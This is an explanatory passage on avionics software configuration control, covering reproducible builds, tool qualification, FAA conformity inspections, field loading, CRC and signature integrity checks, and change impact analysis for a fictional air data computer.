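2. *Restore the environment.* The engineer sets up the computer and tools in issue 2 of the environment index and compares the check value of each tool with the one recorded.
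3. *Follow the build instructions.* The engineer uses issue 4, with the same options in the same order, and starts from an empty folder so that files left over from another build cannot get into the program.
4. *Compare the result with the released binary.* The new file should be 412,880 bytes long and have the check value 9A3F61C8. The engineer can also compare it byte by byte with the master copy.

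If the files are identical, the investigator can rely on the archived source. The developer still has to test the binary, because a match does not show that the program is correct. If kcc 7.2.1 has a fault that produces a wrong instruction, the rebuilt file will contain the same wrong instruction.

If the files differ, the engineer has to find out why. The cause could be as harmless as a date or as serious as a missing correction, and the check value won't match in either case. Some researchers have proposed accepting a rebuild if someone can explain every difference. This means examining the differences after each rebuild and explaining them all correctly, which is unnecessary when the files are identical.

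### Why two builds of the same source can differ

A build is *reproducible* if anyone with the same source code, environment and instructions can create a bit-for-bit identical copy of the result. Compilers do not guarantee this by default. The table lists the usual causes of differences and common remedies.

| Cause | How it changes the binary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | A tool writes the time of the build into the program | Give the tools a fixed date to use instead of the clock |
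| Folder names | The compiler records where each source file was on the disk | Build in the same folder every time, or substitute a fixed name |
| File order | The linker takes files in the order in which the disk lists them, so routines end up at different addresses | Sort the list first |
| Build computer | A script copies in the system version or the number of processor cores | Build in a closed environment that hides such details |
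| Random identifiers | A tool stamps each build with a new number | Switch the stamp off, or calculate it from the source |
| Tool and library versions | A newer compiler generates different instructions, or a script downloads the latest library | Fix the exact versions and keep copies |

Some of these differences have no effect on what the program does. But a different file order can matter in avionics because, on some processors, moving a routine in memory can change how long it takes to run.

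In the talk *reproduce.debian.net* (2026), Levsen, a long-standing member of the project that promotes reproducible builds, put timestamps first and folder names second among the common causes of builds failing to reproduce. *No Snake Oil* (2026) cites earlier research that also found timestamps to be the main cause for packages in Python's public repository.

Dates were a smaller part of the problem in the largest of these studies, *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025). The researchers rebuilt old packages from the collection of Nix, a tool that builds each package in a closed environment from a complete list of its inputs. Of the packages they analysed that differed when rebuilt, 14.8 per cent contained build dates, 2.2 per cent settings copied from the build environment, 2.2 per cent random build identifiers,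 and 1.3 per cent details of the build computer. Nix already sets a fixed date for its tools, which may be why dates were not more common. About 80 per cent of the differing packages matched none of these four patterns, so the causes of most differences remain unknown.

The same study shows how much one tool can affect reproducibility. In June 2020, the share of Python packages that came out identical fell by almost 90 percentage points, to 6 per cent. The researchers traced the fall to an update that changed how pip, Python's standard installer, compiled files, and not to the packages' own source code.

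### How often rebuilding works

None of the recent large studies covers avionics, but they do show which parts of the process tend to fail.

| Study | Software | When rebuilt | Built successfully | Identical to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levsen | Debian's next release, for ordinary PC processors | By May 2026 | – | 97.2% |
| Malka and colleagues | 709,816 Nix package builds from 2017 to 2023 | June to October 2024 | Over 99% | 69% to 91%, depending on the date of the original |
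| Nanni and colleagues | 18,904 Android app versions from 2018 to 2026 | 2026 | 83.7% | 94% of those that built, or about 79% of all |

Debian is a free operating system with tens of thousands of packages. When it builds a package, it records the build environment in a small file, much like an environment index, and its rebuilding service uses that file to recreate the environment. Levsen regards making 100 per cent of packages reproducible as a matter of policy, not technique. Debian made its policy stricter in May 2026. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian now blocks new packages from its next release if nobody can reproduce them, and also blocks existing packages that are no longer reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

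The contrast between Nix and F-Droid is more useful for an avionics developer. Malka and colleagues took the source code and tools for every build from Nix's own store, and nearly everything built, even after seven years. Nanni and colleagues, who rebuilt F-Droid apps, had to download many components from other people's servers. Missing components caused about 76 per cent of their failures, and missing source code another 10 per cent. Older versions failed more often. All these apps had once been reproducible, and most of those that still built came out identical, so the build instructions mostly still worked, but files they needed were no longer available.

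An avionics developer who archives only the source code and a list of tools could have the same trouble. The environment index identifies kcc 7.2.1, but that entry is of little use if the supplier has gone out of business and nobody kept the installer. DO-178C therefore requires developers to be able to retrieve the tools as well as identify them.

### Qualified tools

Some tools do work that a person would otherwise have to do or check. For example, covmeter reports which statements in the ADC-200 program the tests have run. If it wrongly marks a statement as run and nobody checks, that statement could go untested. A developer earns certification credit for such a tool through *tool qualification*. A compiler often doesn't need qualification, because the developer tests the binary it produces.

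The FAA grants this credit for a specific airborne system, and only for the tool version and functions that the developer qualified. If the developer qualified covmeter 5.1 to measure coverage, the credit does not extend to version 5.2 or to a feature of version 5.1 that decides whether a test has passed.

For tools qualified under the older DO-178B, the FAA circular on DO-178C calls for a tool change impact analysis if either the tool or its operational environment changes. Moving covmeter 5.1 to a new operating system would therefore require an analysis, even though its binary is the same. If a tool's qualification is unfinished when FAA staff review the software before a certification test, they should check that the configuration of the tool and its supporting data is documented.

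### When the test environment changes

Developers often test a program before the final aircraft computer exists, using an emulator or a test bench with prototype parts. The bench may change several times during the project. If revision B of the ADC-200 bench had faster memory than the production computer, a program could pass a timing test on the bench but fail it on the production computer. An AI model can likewise behave differently in tests and in use if its serving stack (the hardware, software and settings it runs on) differs between the two.

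In September 2011 the FAA added a chapter on this to its order on software approval. It told staff to check that the applicant's plans:

- described the environment and explained how it differed from the production hardware and software;
- identified the DO-178B objectives for which the applicant would use it;
- set out how the applicant would decide, after a change to the environment, which completed tests to repeat, with a documented analysis wherever it repeated none;
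- described how the applicant would control the environment's configuration, and who was responsible for this;
- provided a system for reporting problems with the environment, open to everyone who used it.

The applicant also had to pass these requirements on to its software suppliers and ensure that they complied.

The FAA deleted this chapter and eleven others in March 2018. It said the topics were either now covered by AC 20-115D and AC 00-69, a circular on best practices, or had been removed, but it did not say which explanation applied to each chapter.

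DO-178C has sections on planning the test environment, controlling the tools and changing the development environment. AC 20-115D adds conditions for developers who want to keep using older processes. A developer who applies DO-178B processes to new software must show by analysis that the development environment has not changed significantly, and EASA has the same condition. A developer who modifies older software under the edition of its original approval must have maintained the environment and still be able to use it. Improvements are allowed if the revised plans include them.

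AC 20-115D does not repeat the old chapter's requirements for a named person in charge of the environment or a separate system for reporting problems with it. A developer could still sensibly keep both. If a tester finds that the test bench sometimes drops a pressure reading, everyone who has used the bench needs to know, because their results may be wrong too.

### Aircraft that outlive their compilers

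An airliner can fly for 30 years, and a manufacturer may keep building the same type for longer. Few compiler suppliers support a version for that long, and the computer that ran it may be impossible to replace. By then, there may be no way to restore the environment in step 2.

The difficulty arises only when the software has to change, for example to correct a fault in year 25. Until then, a factory that makes spare ADC-200 units needs an exact copy of the archived binary, but no compiler. Under DO-178C, the developer should keep that copy readable by choosing storage media that deteriorate slowly and refreshing the data if necessary.

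The developer can store the original computers, which preserves even the parts that are hard to copy, such as a plug-in licence key or a special card for the test rig. But disks, batteries and power supplies can fail in storage, so the developer needs spares and should occasionally run a build to check that everything still works.

Another option is a *virtual machine*, a program that imitates a whole computer and can run an old operating system on new hardware. Nanni and colleagues used virtual machines to recreate environments going back to 2018, but had to make some repairs. Security certificates had expired, and the current version of F-Droid's build software would not run on the oldest system, so they used an older version and altered it to accept newer data files. A developer who saves a complete, working virtual machine at release avoids much of this work, but must still make sure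 that future computers can run it.

An engineer can test a virtual machine by using it to regenerate the released binary of the ADC-200. An exact match is strong evidence that the old compiler works properly on the virtual machine. The evidence is weaker for a corrected program, which might use a part of the compiler that the released program did not. A match also provides little evidence about test equipment, where the timing of signals may depend on the original hardware.

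The developer can instead move to a current compiler and verify the software again. The new compiler will almost certainly produce a different binary, so the developer has to analyse which tests to repeat. This may be expensive for a one-line correction. Under AC 20-115D, a developer who can no longer use the original environment also has to update its processes to DO-178C before modifying the software.

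For a program that will need regular changes, it makes sense to move to a new build environment while the old one still works. The developer can then build the same source with both compilers, run the same tests on both binaries and investigate any differences. Once the old compiler is gone, the developer can compare new binaries only with the old ones in the archive.

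## Checking that the tested and installed software is the approved build

The configuration index lists the files in an approved build, but it can't show which files are in a particular computer. A technician may have fetched an old version from the library, or a transfer may have stopped halfway. Chapter 4 of the FAA's 2018 order on software approval describes two inspections that check for such mistakes before certification tests. The *part conformity inspection* covers the computer and the software in it. The *installation conformity inspection* comes later and covers the software on the aircraft.

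### Inspecting the part

The part inspection applies to every test for which the applicant wants certification credit, including laboratory tests of how the equipment withstands its environment. An FAA engineer and an FAA inspector divide the work.

The engineer establishes that the software baseline complies with its type design and the developer's plans, either by reviewing it or by relying on an authorised designee's approval. The engineer also checks that the software intended for the unit matches that baseline and that its records are up to date. The inspector then verifies four things:

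1. The right build and load files came out of the library.
2. The people who built and loaded the software followed the approved instructions.
3. The part numbers, versions and any integrity checks are correct in the unit itself.
4. The test set-up matches the approved test plan.

Suppose the ADC-200, the invented air data computer, is about to be tested with its corrected program, 7310-0410-06. If a technician takes version 05 from the library by mistake, the inspector can notice at step 1 and again at step 3. If the technician takes the right source files but compiles them with the wrong options, the part number will look correct, and the inspector can find the error only from the build record or the check value. Step 4 covers mistakes outside the unit, such as a pressure hose on the wrong port.

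Some environmental tests use a special program instead of the one that will fly. On a vibration rig, for example, a test program might switch every output on and off to reveal loose connections. The manufacturer also has to verify this program and control its configuration, because a program that failed to switch one of the outputs would miss a fault there. The inspection covers the program as part of the test set-up.

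The FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), its general order on certification projects, adds a checklist for inspectors. One question is whether records show that the object code was compiled from released source code by approved procedures. A correct check value shows only that the unit contains the binary listed in the index, and that binary could still have come from a draft of the source code.

### Inspecting the installation

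The FAA requires an installation inspection whenever it conducts a ground test of the whole aircraft or a certification flight test. By then, the part inspection must be complete and the engineer must have approved the loading procedure. The request to the inspector gives the software's part number or version, which must also appear in the configuration index or a similar document.

The inspector confirms that the right software is in the right hardware, that it loaded by the approved procedure and that it starts up correctly. The loading equipment or procedure should produce an error message if the part numbers do not match or the load fails. There are two ways to carry out the inspection:

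- *By witness.* The inspector watches someone load the software into the actual unit, sees an integrity check confirm the load and sees the program start.
- *By records.* The inspector obtains the manufacturer's records of the load. These should identify the aircraft, the hardware by part number and serial number, and the software by part number and version. They should also show when and how the loading took place and that it succeeded.

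Records are useful when a unit arrives with its software already loaded, but they have to be matched to the unit by serial number, because every ADC-200 of the same design has the same hardware part number, 7310-0100-02. If the record describes unit 0042 and a mechanic has since replaced it with unit 0057, the record is still accurate for unit 0042 but doesn't identify the software now on the aircraft.

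The restriction on changing an aircraft before a test also applies to its software. After the final ground inspection, the FAA allows further work only if the inspector agrees.

### Flight tests with unfinished software

Developers often want to fly a program before they finish verifying it, because flight tests reveal problems that laboratory tests do not. The FAA authorises official flight tests with a document called a *type inspection authorization*. The FAA's instructions for the form allow staff to issue one before they finish examining the technical data, if the aircraft or component appears likely to meet the regulations.

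Unfinished software still has to be identified. Under chapter 4, a designee can approve a baseline specifically for FAA testing, which is a narrower approval than the final product needs. One stated purpose of the inspections is to document the tested configuration well in case the hardware or software changes later. If the applicant flies program 06 and then delivers program 07, an engineer can use that record to work out which flight results might no longer apply.

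The test aircraft may also differ from its design data in known ways. The FAA's project manager evaluates how each difference affects safety and the validity of the test. An unfinished coverage measurement on the ADC-200 might be acceptable for a flight that tests the radios. An airspeed reading that lags might be safe on a calm day with a second instrument aboard, but still invalidate a test of how quickly the aircraft accelerates.

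In August 2019 the FAA issued more specific criteria in Notice 8110.117, *Software and Airborne Electronic Hardware Criteria for Supporting Conformity Inspections*. The notice superseded chapter 4 and the matching parts of the general order. It also set criteria for software whose *development assurance*, the planned work of showing that it meets its objectives, was incomplete when the FAA authorised flight tests. The FAA now lists the notice as inactive and no longer provides the text on its website.

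The FAA's web page of planned documents, *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, has caused some confusion because it is marked as updated in June 2024 but still describes Notice 8110.117 as planned for 2021. The number and title match the 2019 notice, so this is not a successor. The page also announces 8110.49B, a revision of the software order that would mainly delete chapter 4.

As of December 2026, chapter 4 of Order 8110.49A is most likely in force again, together with the general order. The notice that displaced it is inactive, and there is no sign that the FAA has issued 8110.49B. The FAA did issue a hardware order from the same list of plans, *Airborne Electronic Hardware Approval Guidelines* (2024). A separate list of current policy, also called the FAA's *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, still included 8110.49A in May 2024.

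The general order also refers inspectors to chapter 4. This is weaker evidence that the chapter applies, because the 2023 revision mainly updated the names of FAA offices and could have left an old reference in place. If chapter 4 does apply, applicants with unfinished software have only its general provisions, so they would be wise to agree on the details with the FAA before the flight.

### Loading software in service

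Once an aircraft is in service, mechanics load new software without an FAA inspector beside them. The equipment and the procedure have to catch mistakes instead. In AC 20-115D, its circular on DO-178C, the FAA sets four requirements for field-loadable software:

- The developer supplies the information that the system's designers need to follow DO-178C's guidance on field loading.
- The software has protection against corruption and partial loading, to a standard that suits its software level.
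- Someone can verify the part number once the software is in the equipment.
- Nobody can switch on the loading function by accident in flight or in any other safety-critical phase.

Partial loading is dangerous because the resulting software may still run, even though no index lists it and nobody has tested it. If a cable comes loose three-quarters of the way through an update, the ADC-200 could hold the beginning of program 06 and the end of program 05.

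The files usually follow ARINC 665, ARINC's standard for loadable software. It covers both the software part and the *media set* that carries it, such as a group of discs. A binary header file describes the load. Developers can instead write a definition file in XML, a common text format, under a related standard, ARINC 838. In December 2025, ARINC added general guidance on distribution, loading and integrity checks in *Common Terminology and Functions for Software Distribution and Loading*.

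#### Reading the part number back

In 2018 the FAA deleted the chapter on field loading from its older order on software approval, but the chapter still describes careful practice well. Mechanics were to read the software part number from the unit before and after maintenance and record it in the log. If the number was wrong or the integrity check failed, they were to treat the system as not working. The aircraft could then fly only if its list of permitted defects included that system.

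Some equipment, unlike the ADC-200, has a single part number for hardware and software together. After loading new software on such equipment, the mechanic had to change the nameplate and check electronically that the nameplate and the software were an approved pair.

The FAA often did not need to evaluate the loading device, because if the unit checks the file after the transfer, a faulty loader will cause a failed load, which is inconvenient but safe. If the unit did not check the file, the FAA wanted to approve the onboard loading system and its procedures.

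#### Mixed loads on redundant units

Many aircraft carry two or three copies of an important computer. Suppose a mechanic updates the left ADC-200 to program 06, but the load on the right unit fails and it stays on program 05. Both programs are approved builds, but the left unit now fully shows a sudden change in airspeed within 200 milliseconds, while the right can take 400. A monitor that compares the two might report a fault every time the aircraft meets a gust.

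Under the deleted chapter, the applicant had to decide in advance whether different loads could be mixed, what to do if only some units loaded successfully, and whether the aircraft could depart in that state. The approved installation document, such as a service bulletin, had to specify which mixtures were allowed. AC 20-115D does not repeat these rules explicitly, but airlines still need to know what to do in these cases. For the ADC-200, the manufacturer might tell mechanics to reinstall program 05 in the left unit until both units can take program 06.

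### How a cyclic redundancy check works

The integrity check on a load is often a *cyclic redundancy check*, or CRC. The computer treats the file as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number called the *generator* and keeps the remainder as the check value. During the division, the computer subtracts without carrying or borrowing, writing 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ.

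A real file is too long to work through by hand, but a four-bit message will do. Take the message 1101 and the generator 1011. The generator has four bits, so the remainder has three, and the calculation starts by adding three zeros to the message:

```
1101000
1011
-------
0110000
 1011
-------
0011100
  1011
-------
0001010
   1011
-------
0000001
```

The check value is 001. The sender replaces the three zeros with it to get 1101001, which divides by the generator with no remainder. The receiver repeats the division, and any remainder means something has changed.

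A change goes undetected only if the pattern of flipped bits is a multiple of the generator. With n message bits and r check bits, there are 2ⁿ⁺ʳ − 1 possible error patterns, of which 2ⁿ − 1 are multiples. The undetected share is therefore very close to 1 in 2ʳ. In the small example it is 15 out of 127, or about 12 per cent. For a 32-bit check it is about 1 in 4.3 billion.

That figure applies when every pattern of errors is equally likely. Real faults often flip only a few bits, or several bits close together, and a well-chosen CRC detects these more reliably. A 32-bit CRC detects every error confined to a stretch of 32 bits or fewer, because such a pattern is too short to be a multiple of the 33-bit generator.

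A simple checksum that adds up the bytes of a file cannot detect that two bytes have swapped places. If someone changes the constant 0.97 in a text file to 0.79, the sum stays the same. A 32-bit CRC is certain to detect this change because the two digits occupy 16 neighbouring bits. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a 2015 study for the FAA by Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, found that CRCs were often dramatically better than checksums. It also found that engineers sometimes copied poor methods from older systems because they assumed that anything in wide use must be good.

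The paper's main measure of a code is its *Hamming distance*, the smallest number of flipped bits that can escape detection. The distance is 3 in the small example because flipping any one or two bits leaves a remainder, but flipping three in the pattern 1011 does not. It depends on the length of the data as well as the generator, so a CRC that suits a short message may give a weaker guarantee for a large program.

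Koopman and colleagues recommend choosing a code by comparing the probability of an undetected error with the probability the system can tolerate. If one load in 10,000 suffered random corruption, about one load in 43 trillion would be corrupt and still pass a 32-bit CRC. This estimate depends on the assumption about the faults. If the field that gives the file's length is corrupted, for instance, the computer may read the check value from the wrong place, and the CRC's usual guarantees no longer hold.

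A CRC is also good at detecting an accidental mix-up between two builds, but it is less good at identifying files in a large archive. The chance that two particular files share a 32-bit value is 1 in 4.3 billion. But 10,000 different files form about 50 million pairs, so the chance that at least one pair shares a value is about 1.2 per cent. An index that lists each file's part number, size and check value avoids the ambiguity.

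### Why a CRC is easy to forge

The check value doesn't protect against someone who changes a file on purpose. The messages 0110 and 1101 both have the check value 001, because they differ by exactly the generator's pattern. Similarly, anyone who flips bits in the ADC-200 program in the pattern of the 33-bit generator, anywhere in the file, gets a different program with the same check value.

An attacker can also make a deliberate change and keep the original check value. Suppose someone alters a limit in the program, which changes the check value. If the file has 32 neighbouring bits that do not matter, perhaps in an unused part, exactly one setting of those bits will restore the original value, and a laptop can calculate it almost instantly. The generator is normally public, so the attacker needs no secret information.

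A *cryptographic hash* is a check value designed to prevent this. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any practical size into a 256-bit value. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the value unpredictably, so an attacker has no known way to calculate which changes would produce a given value. No publicly known attack on the full algorithm is much better than trial and error, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to match a given file, or roughly 4 × 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion attempts per second.

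A dishonest supplier has an easier task because it can prepare both files, a good one for approval and a bad one for delivery. Finding any two files with the same SHA-256 value still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or some ten trillion years at the same speed. An AI developer could identify a model's weights with the same kind of hash.

CRCs remain useful because they are fast. Chip maker Microchip's guide *Cyclic Redundancy Check* describes a processor that computes a CRC over its program and starts it only if the result matches the value stored with the program. According to the guide, a CRC is faster than a hash but less secure because it does not check authenticity.

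### Digital signatures

A hash alone also fails if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash, because the two will match. A *digital signature* lets the airline detect the replacement. The supplier computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key that nobody else has. The airline computes the hash again and uses the supplier's public key to check the signature. A certificate from a trusted organisation shows that the public key belongs to the supplier.

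Aviation uses both CRCs and digital signatures to protect software. ARINC supplies sample code for 32-bit and 64-bit CRCs with its ARINC 838 standard. ARINC 835, *Guidance for Security of Loadable Software Parts Using Digital Signatures*, covers signatures and has a new edition (2025). The public summary of that edition does not name a hash algorithm, though SHA-256 is a common choice for signatures in general.

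The Aerospace Industries Association's *Civil Aviation Software Cybersecurity Recommendations* (2022) calls for the supplier to sign the software and the airline to check the signature on receipt and again just before every load. The second check matters because the file may have spent months on a server or memory stick since the first. If the supplier's certificate has been revoked, the loader should refuse to store or load the file.

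The three accepted ways of signing at the time were an Airbus method and a Boeing method under ARINC 835, and a signed package called a *crate* under ARINC 827. ARINC designed the crate for a single transfer between two parties. An airline that relies on it all the way to the aircraft has to keep the crate intact, because unpacking it early would separate the software from its signature.

The Aerospace Industries Association also urged companies to replace ordinary loaders with secure ones that can check signatures and keep security logs. It acknowledged that this would be expensive and allowed companies to make the change on different schedules, so signed and unsigned software would both be in use for some time.

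After loading, the mechanic still needs the part number and an integrity check from the computer itself. A valid signature does not show that a file is right for a particular aircraft, because the correction files for types X and Y would both carry one. A check in the loader cannot detect corruption on the last few metres of cable to the computer.

### Why an exact copy was not enough

Third parties can make replacement parts for certified aircraft under a *parts manufacturer approval*. One way to get this approval is to show that the part's design is identical to one the FAA has already approved. The FAA's older order had a chapter on using this method for field-loadable software, but the agency also deleted that chapter in 2018. The FAA explained that a disc was only the carrier, and that it was approving the program as it would exist in the aircraft computer.

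A company with a licence could show that it had obtained the design from the certificate holder. Without a licence, it had to prove that its software was identical, which it could do with a bit-by-bit comparison. Metal brackets can't be matched this exactly, because no two are the same down to the last atom. Identical binaries contain the same instructions, so on identical computers any test result for one should hold for the other.

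The FAA still required the design data as well, including all six items of the software's type design. It said the data were needed to show that the development process was identical and to support *continued airworthiness*, which means keeping the product safe after approval.

The second reason is more persuasive. Suppose a company sold an airline a perfect copy of program 7310-0410-05. When a tester discovered the slow airspeed reading, the copy would have the same fault. With only the binary, the company would struggle to correct it, because it would need the Design Description to find the cause, the source code to make the correction and the test procedures to check the result.

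The first reason is that the process that produced the original binary is part of the evidence for it. DO-178C relies on reviews and analyses because tests can't cover every situation, and a reader can't recover those reviews from the binary. It is reasonable to argue that an exact copy should inherit the evidence the FAA accepted when it approved the original. That argument becomes weaker with the first change, because someone then has to decide which of the old reviews still apply.

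A company without a licence would rarely have had a competitor's source code, so the rule must have left this route open to very few. The FAA also treated every later design change by an unlicensed company as major, and the company had to get it approved in the same way as the original. A licensed company could work with the certificate holder to determine whether a change was major or minor.

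## Change impact analysis: what a new build may keep from the old approval

*Change impact analysis* identifies what a change affects and what the developer must verify again, which determines how much of the old evidence the new build can keep. To correct the slow airspeed reading in the ADC-200, the fictional air data computer, the developer changed one design document and one source file. Repeating every review and test on the new build would be very slow for a large program, but testing only the changed routine could miss an effect somewhere else.

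### The procedure

DO-178C covers changes to existing software in section 12.1. In AC 20-115D, the FAA calls for a change impact analysis whenever a developer modifies software approved under an earlier edition. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), also known as AC 00-69, adds some detail on what the analysis should contain. For the ADC-200, the steps would be:

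1. *Name the released baseline.* The analysis starts from product 7310-0400-03, as defined in issue 3 of its configuration index. Without a fixed starting point, nobody could check whether the list of changes was complete.
2. *List the changes.* The developer lists the problem reports it intends to correct, any related change requests and any functions it will add or switch on. Here there is one problem report and no new function.
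3. *Trace what they affect.* An engineer follows the links from the changed design to the code and the tests. The file altitude.c has not changed, but it uses the airspeed to choose a pressure correction. A noisier airspeed could therefore make the altitude noisier too.
4. *Decide what to verify again.* The developer repeats the airspeed tests and any altitude tests in which the speed changes. It keeps the old results for the start-up checks, which do not use the airspeed.
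5. *Do the verification.* The team runs the chosen tests on the new program, 7310-0410-06. An unexpected result may mean that the analysis missed something.
6. *Report the result.* The developer summarises the analysis in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which sets out how the project will satisfy the authority, or in the Software Accomplishment Summary.

The review of altitude.c carries over because the file is unchanged. The old start-up results came from program 05, which the updated aircraft will no longer carry. The developer can keep them only because the analysis gives a reason why program 06 would produce the same results.

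AC 00-69 lists eight kinds of change to consider: changes to the software level, the development or verification environment, the processes, the tools, the hardware, the configuration data, the interfaces, and the requirements, design and code. For each one that applies, the developer describes the impact and the work needed to deal with it.

### The ten analyses in the older order

Chapter 11 of the FAA's older order on software approval was more specific. It listed ten analyses, and applicants were to use whichever were relevant.

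Suppose an autopilot uses the airspeed from the ADC-200. The corrected signal is quicker but noisier, so the autopilot's supplier adds a filter to smooth it. The new version also records rejected readings for maintenance staff.

| Analysis | What the engineer has to establish | In the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Which requirements, code and tests the change affects | The filter needs a new requirement, new code and new tests |
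| Memory margin | Whether enough memory remains | The record of rejected readings takes up space |
| Timing margin | Whether every task still meets its deadline | The filter adds calculations to each cycle |
| Data flow | Whether components still exchange the right data | The speed control now receives filtered airspeed |
| Control flow | Whether components still run in the right order and under the right conditions | The filter has to run before the speed control |
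| Input and output | Whether data buses and other connections can carry the load | Sending the record to a maintenance computer adds traffic |
| Development environment and process | Whether new tools or settings affect the program | No effect if the supplier uses the same tools and settings |
| Operational characteristics | Whether new gains, filters, limits or fault handling cause harm | The filter delays the signal, so the aircraft might overshoot the selected speed |
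| Certification maintenance requirements | Whether the aircraft needs new or different compulsory maintenance checks | The filter might hide a sensor that is slowly failing |
| Partitioning | Whether the barriers between parts of the program still work | The record must not overwrite memory that the flight functions use |

The analysis could be brief for a small change to a simple system, but a complex and highly critical system might need a detailed study. The FAA warned that the list did not cover everything.

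Some components are affected without being changed, as altitude.c was. For updates to software from before DO-178B, the FAA did not always expect the developer to remeasure how thoroughly the tests exercised the code inside such a component. The developer still had to test the component's connections with other components and the requirements for the affected functions.

The FAA deleted chapter 11 in March 2018. AC 00-69 is the nearest replacement, but it covers the subject in about a page and does not list memory and timing margins separately. It is also only advisory, and the FAA describes its contents as best practices "not intended as guidance". A developer can still use the ten analyses as a checklist, and leaving out the timing analysis would be unwise for software with tight timing deadlines.

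### Warning signs with numbers

Chapter 11 also listed changes that could harm safety or operation, such as an increase in the pilots' workload or a change to the warnings they receive. Four of the signs came with figures:

- less than 5 per cent of the memory remains;
- less than 10 per cent of the available time remains, or the margin is unpredictable;
- less than 5 per cent of the input or output capacity remains, for example on a data bus;
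- the developer has to redo more than 50 per cent of the coverage analysis for data and control coupling.

Two components have *data coupling* when one depends on data from the other, and *control coupling* when one influences whether or when the other runs. The coverage analysis shows whether the tests have exercised these connections. If a developer has to redo more than half of that analysis, the change may have altered connections across much of the program, even if it touched only a few files.

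The autopilot repeats its work every 20 milliseconds, a period called a *frame*. Its worst-case execution time, the longest that the work can take in any frame, rises from 17.2 to 18.2 milliseconds. The timing margins are:

- before the change: (20 − 17.2) / 20 = 14 per cent;
- after the change: (20 − 18.2) / 20 = 9 per cent.

The program also uses more of the computer's 2,048 kilobytes of memory.

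| Resource | Used before | Used after | Margin before | Margin after | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per frame | 17.2 ms | 18.2 ms | 14% | 9% | Yes, below 10% |
| Memory | 1,880 KB | 1,925 KB | 8.2% | 6.0% | No, above 5% |

The new program still meets its deadline with 1.8 milliseconds to spare, so the sign does not mean that it has failed. But worst-case execution time is usually an estimate, because engineers cannot run a sizeable program with every possible input. If the estimates were 10 per cent too low, the old program would still finish in time, with a true worst case of 18.9 milliseconds, but the new one could take 20.02 milliseconds and overrun its frame.

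The chapter gave no reason for its figures, but it may have set a wider margin for time because engineers can usually work out memory use more exactly than execution time. The thresholds were examples of a possible safety effect, not fixed limits, so the supplier could still justify a 9 per cent margin with a good enough timing analysis, or it could simplify the filter.

### Why a new compiler affects so much more

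A new version of the compiler may produce different instructions for every routine in the program, even if the supplier leaves the source code alone. In that case, the list of changed source files is empty, and trace links from requirements to source code and tests will not show any difference.

If the autopilot has 300 source files and 5,000 test cases, the filter change might affect two files and require the supplier to repeat 180 tests. The new compiler could change the binary code produced from all 300 files, which would put all 5,000 test results in doubt.

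Compiler optimisation settings can change a program's results as well as its speed and memory use. Some settings let the compiler reorder additions, and because computers round after each addition, the order can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A program that raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.6 would raise it only with the first order.

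The reviews of the requirements, design and source code remain valid when the compiler changes, and so do any test procedures and expected results that come from the requirements. At Level A, however, DO-178C calls for extra verification of any code the compiler adds that doesn't correspond directly to the source, and a new compiler may add different code.

In chapter 11, the FAA included new compiler versions, new compiler options and changes in optimisation in the analysis of the development environment. It counted an environment change that altered the binary as a possible threat to safety.

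The supplier can try to reduce the work by comparing the old and new binaries. If they are identical, all the results still apply. If only a few routines differ, the supplier could argue that the results for the others still apply, but it would also have to check the timing of any routine that had moved in memory. If the tests are automated, running all 5,000 again may take less work than justifying skipping some.

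### Major and minor changes

The analysis also helps determine how closely the authority examines a change. 14 CFR 21.93 classifies a change to an aircraft, engine or propeller as *minor* if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or other characteristics affecting airworthiness. All other changes are *major*, apart from some special categories, such as changes that may increase noise.

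Equipment with its own approval under a technical standard order follows 14 CFR 21.619, *Design changes* (eCFR). That rule defines "major" and "minor" changes differently from the rule for changes to a type design.

| | Aircraft, engine or propeller | Equipment approved under a technical standard order |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change | No appreciable effect on airworthiness | Any change that is not major |
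| Major change | Any other change | A change so extensive that it needs a substantially complete investigation of compliance |
| Route for a minor change | Approval by a method the FAA accepts, possibly before the FAA receives the data | The manufacturer makes the change without further approval and sends the FAA any revised data it needs |
| Route for a major change | The applicant submits the data, shows that the change and affected areas comply, and certifies this | The manufacturer gives the equipment a new type or model designation and applies for a new authorisation |

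The autopilot's new filter could therefore be a minor change to the equipment and a major change to the aircraft. The manufacturer would keep the model number and could identify the new version by a new part number.

The older FAA order said some software changes might be minor, such as changing a gain, which sets how strongly a system responds, to a value within the range already tested, reformatting maintenance information, or choosing another option that the developer had already verified. The FAA told its staff not to judge whether a change was minor by counting the lines changed. In the ADC-200, changing the number of readings from eight to four might alter a single character, but it halves the longest delay in the airspeed.

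The applicant proposes the classification. Under chapter 11, a company could ask the FAA to approve its procedure for classifying changes and, once it was approved, had to follow it for every change. A company without an approved procedure had to tell the FAA about each planned change, propose a classification and get the FAA's agreement.

For minor changes, the FAA mostly oversaw and periodically reviewed the company's process, but the company still had to verify and document each change. For major changes, the FAA or an authorised designee reviewed the plan or a summary of the analysis, then checked that the accomplishment summary contained the results. The manufacturer was not to install equipment with a change classified as minor on flying aircraft until the FAA or a designee agreed with the classification.

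### Reusing software approved under an older edition

Many airborne programs gained their approval under DO-178, DO-178A or DO-178B. AC 20-115D has a flow chart for developers who want to use such a program again, with or without changes. Suppose an earlier computer, the ADC-100, has software approved under DO-178A at Level 2, the middle of that edition's three levels. Its developer would proceed as follows:

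1. *Check the service history.* Besides the open problem reports, the developer looks for safety-related problems in service and *airworthiness directives*, which are legally binding orders to correct an unsafe condition. It also corrects any related faults in its own process before reusing the program.
2. *Compare the software levels.* Level 2 under DO-178A is acceptable for a new use at Level B, C or D, but not at Level A. For Level A, the developer would have to upgrade the existing development records and its processes to DO-178C.
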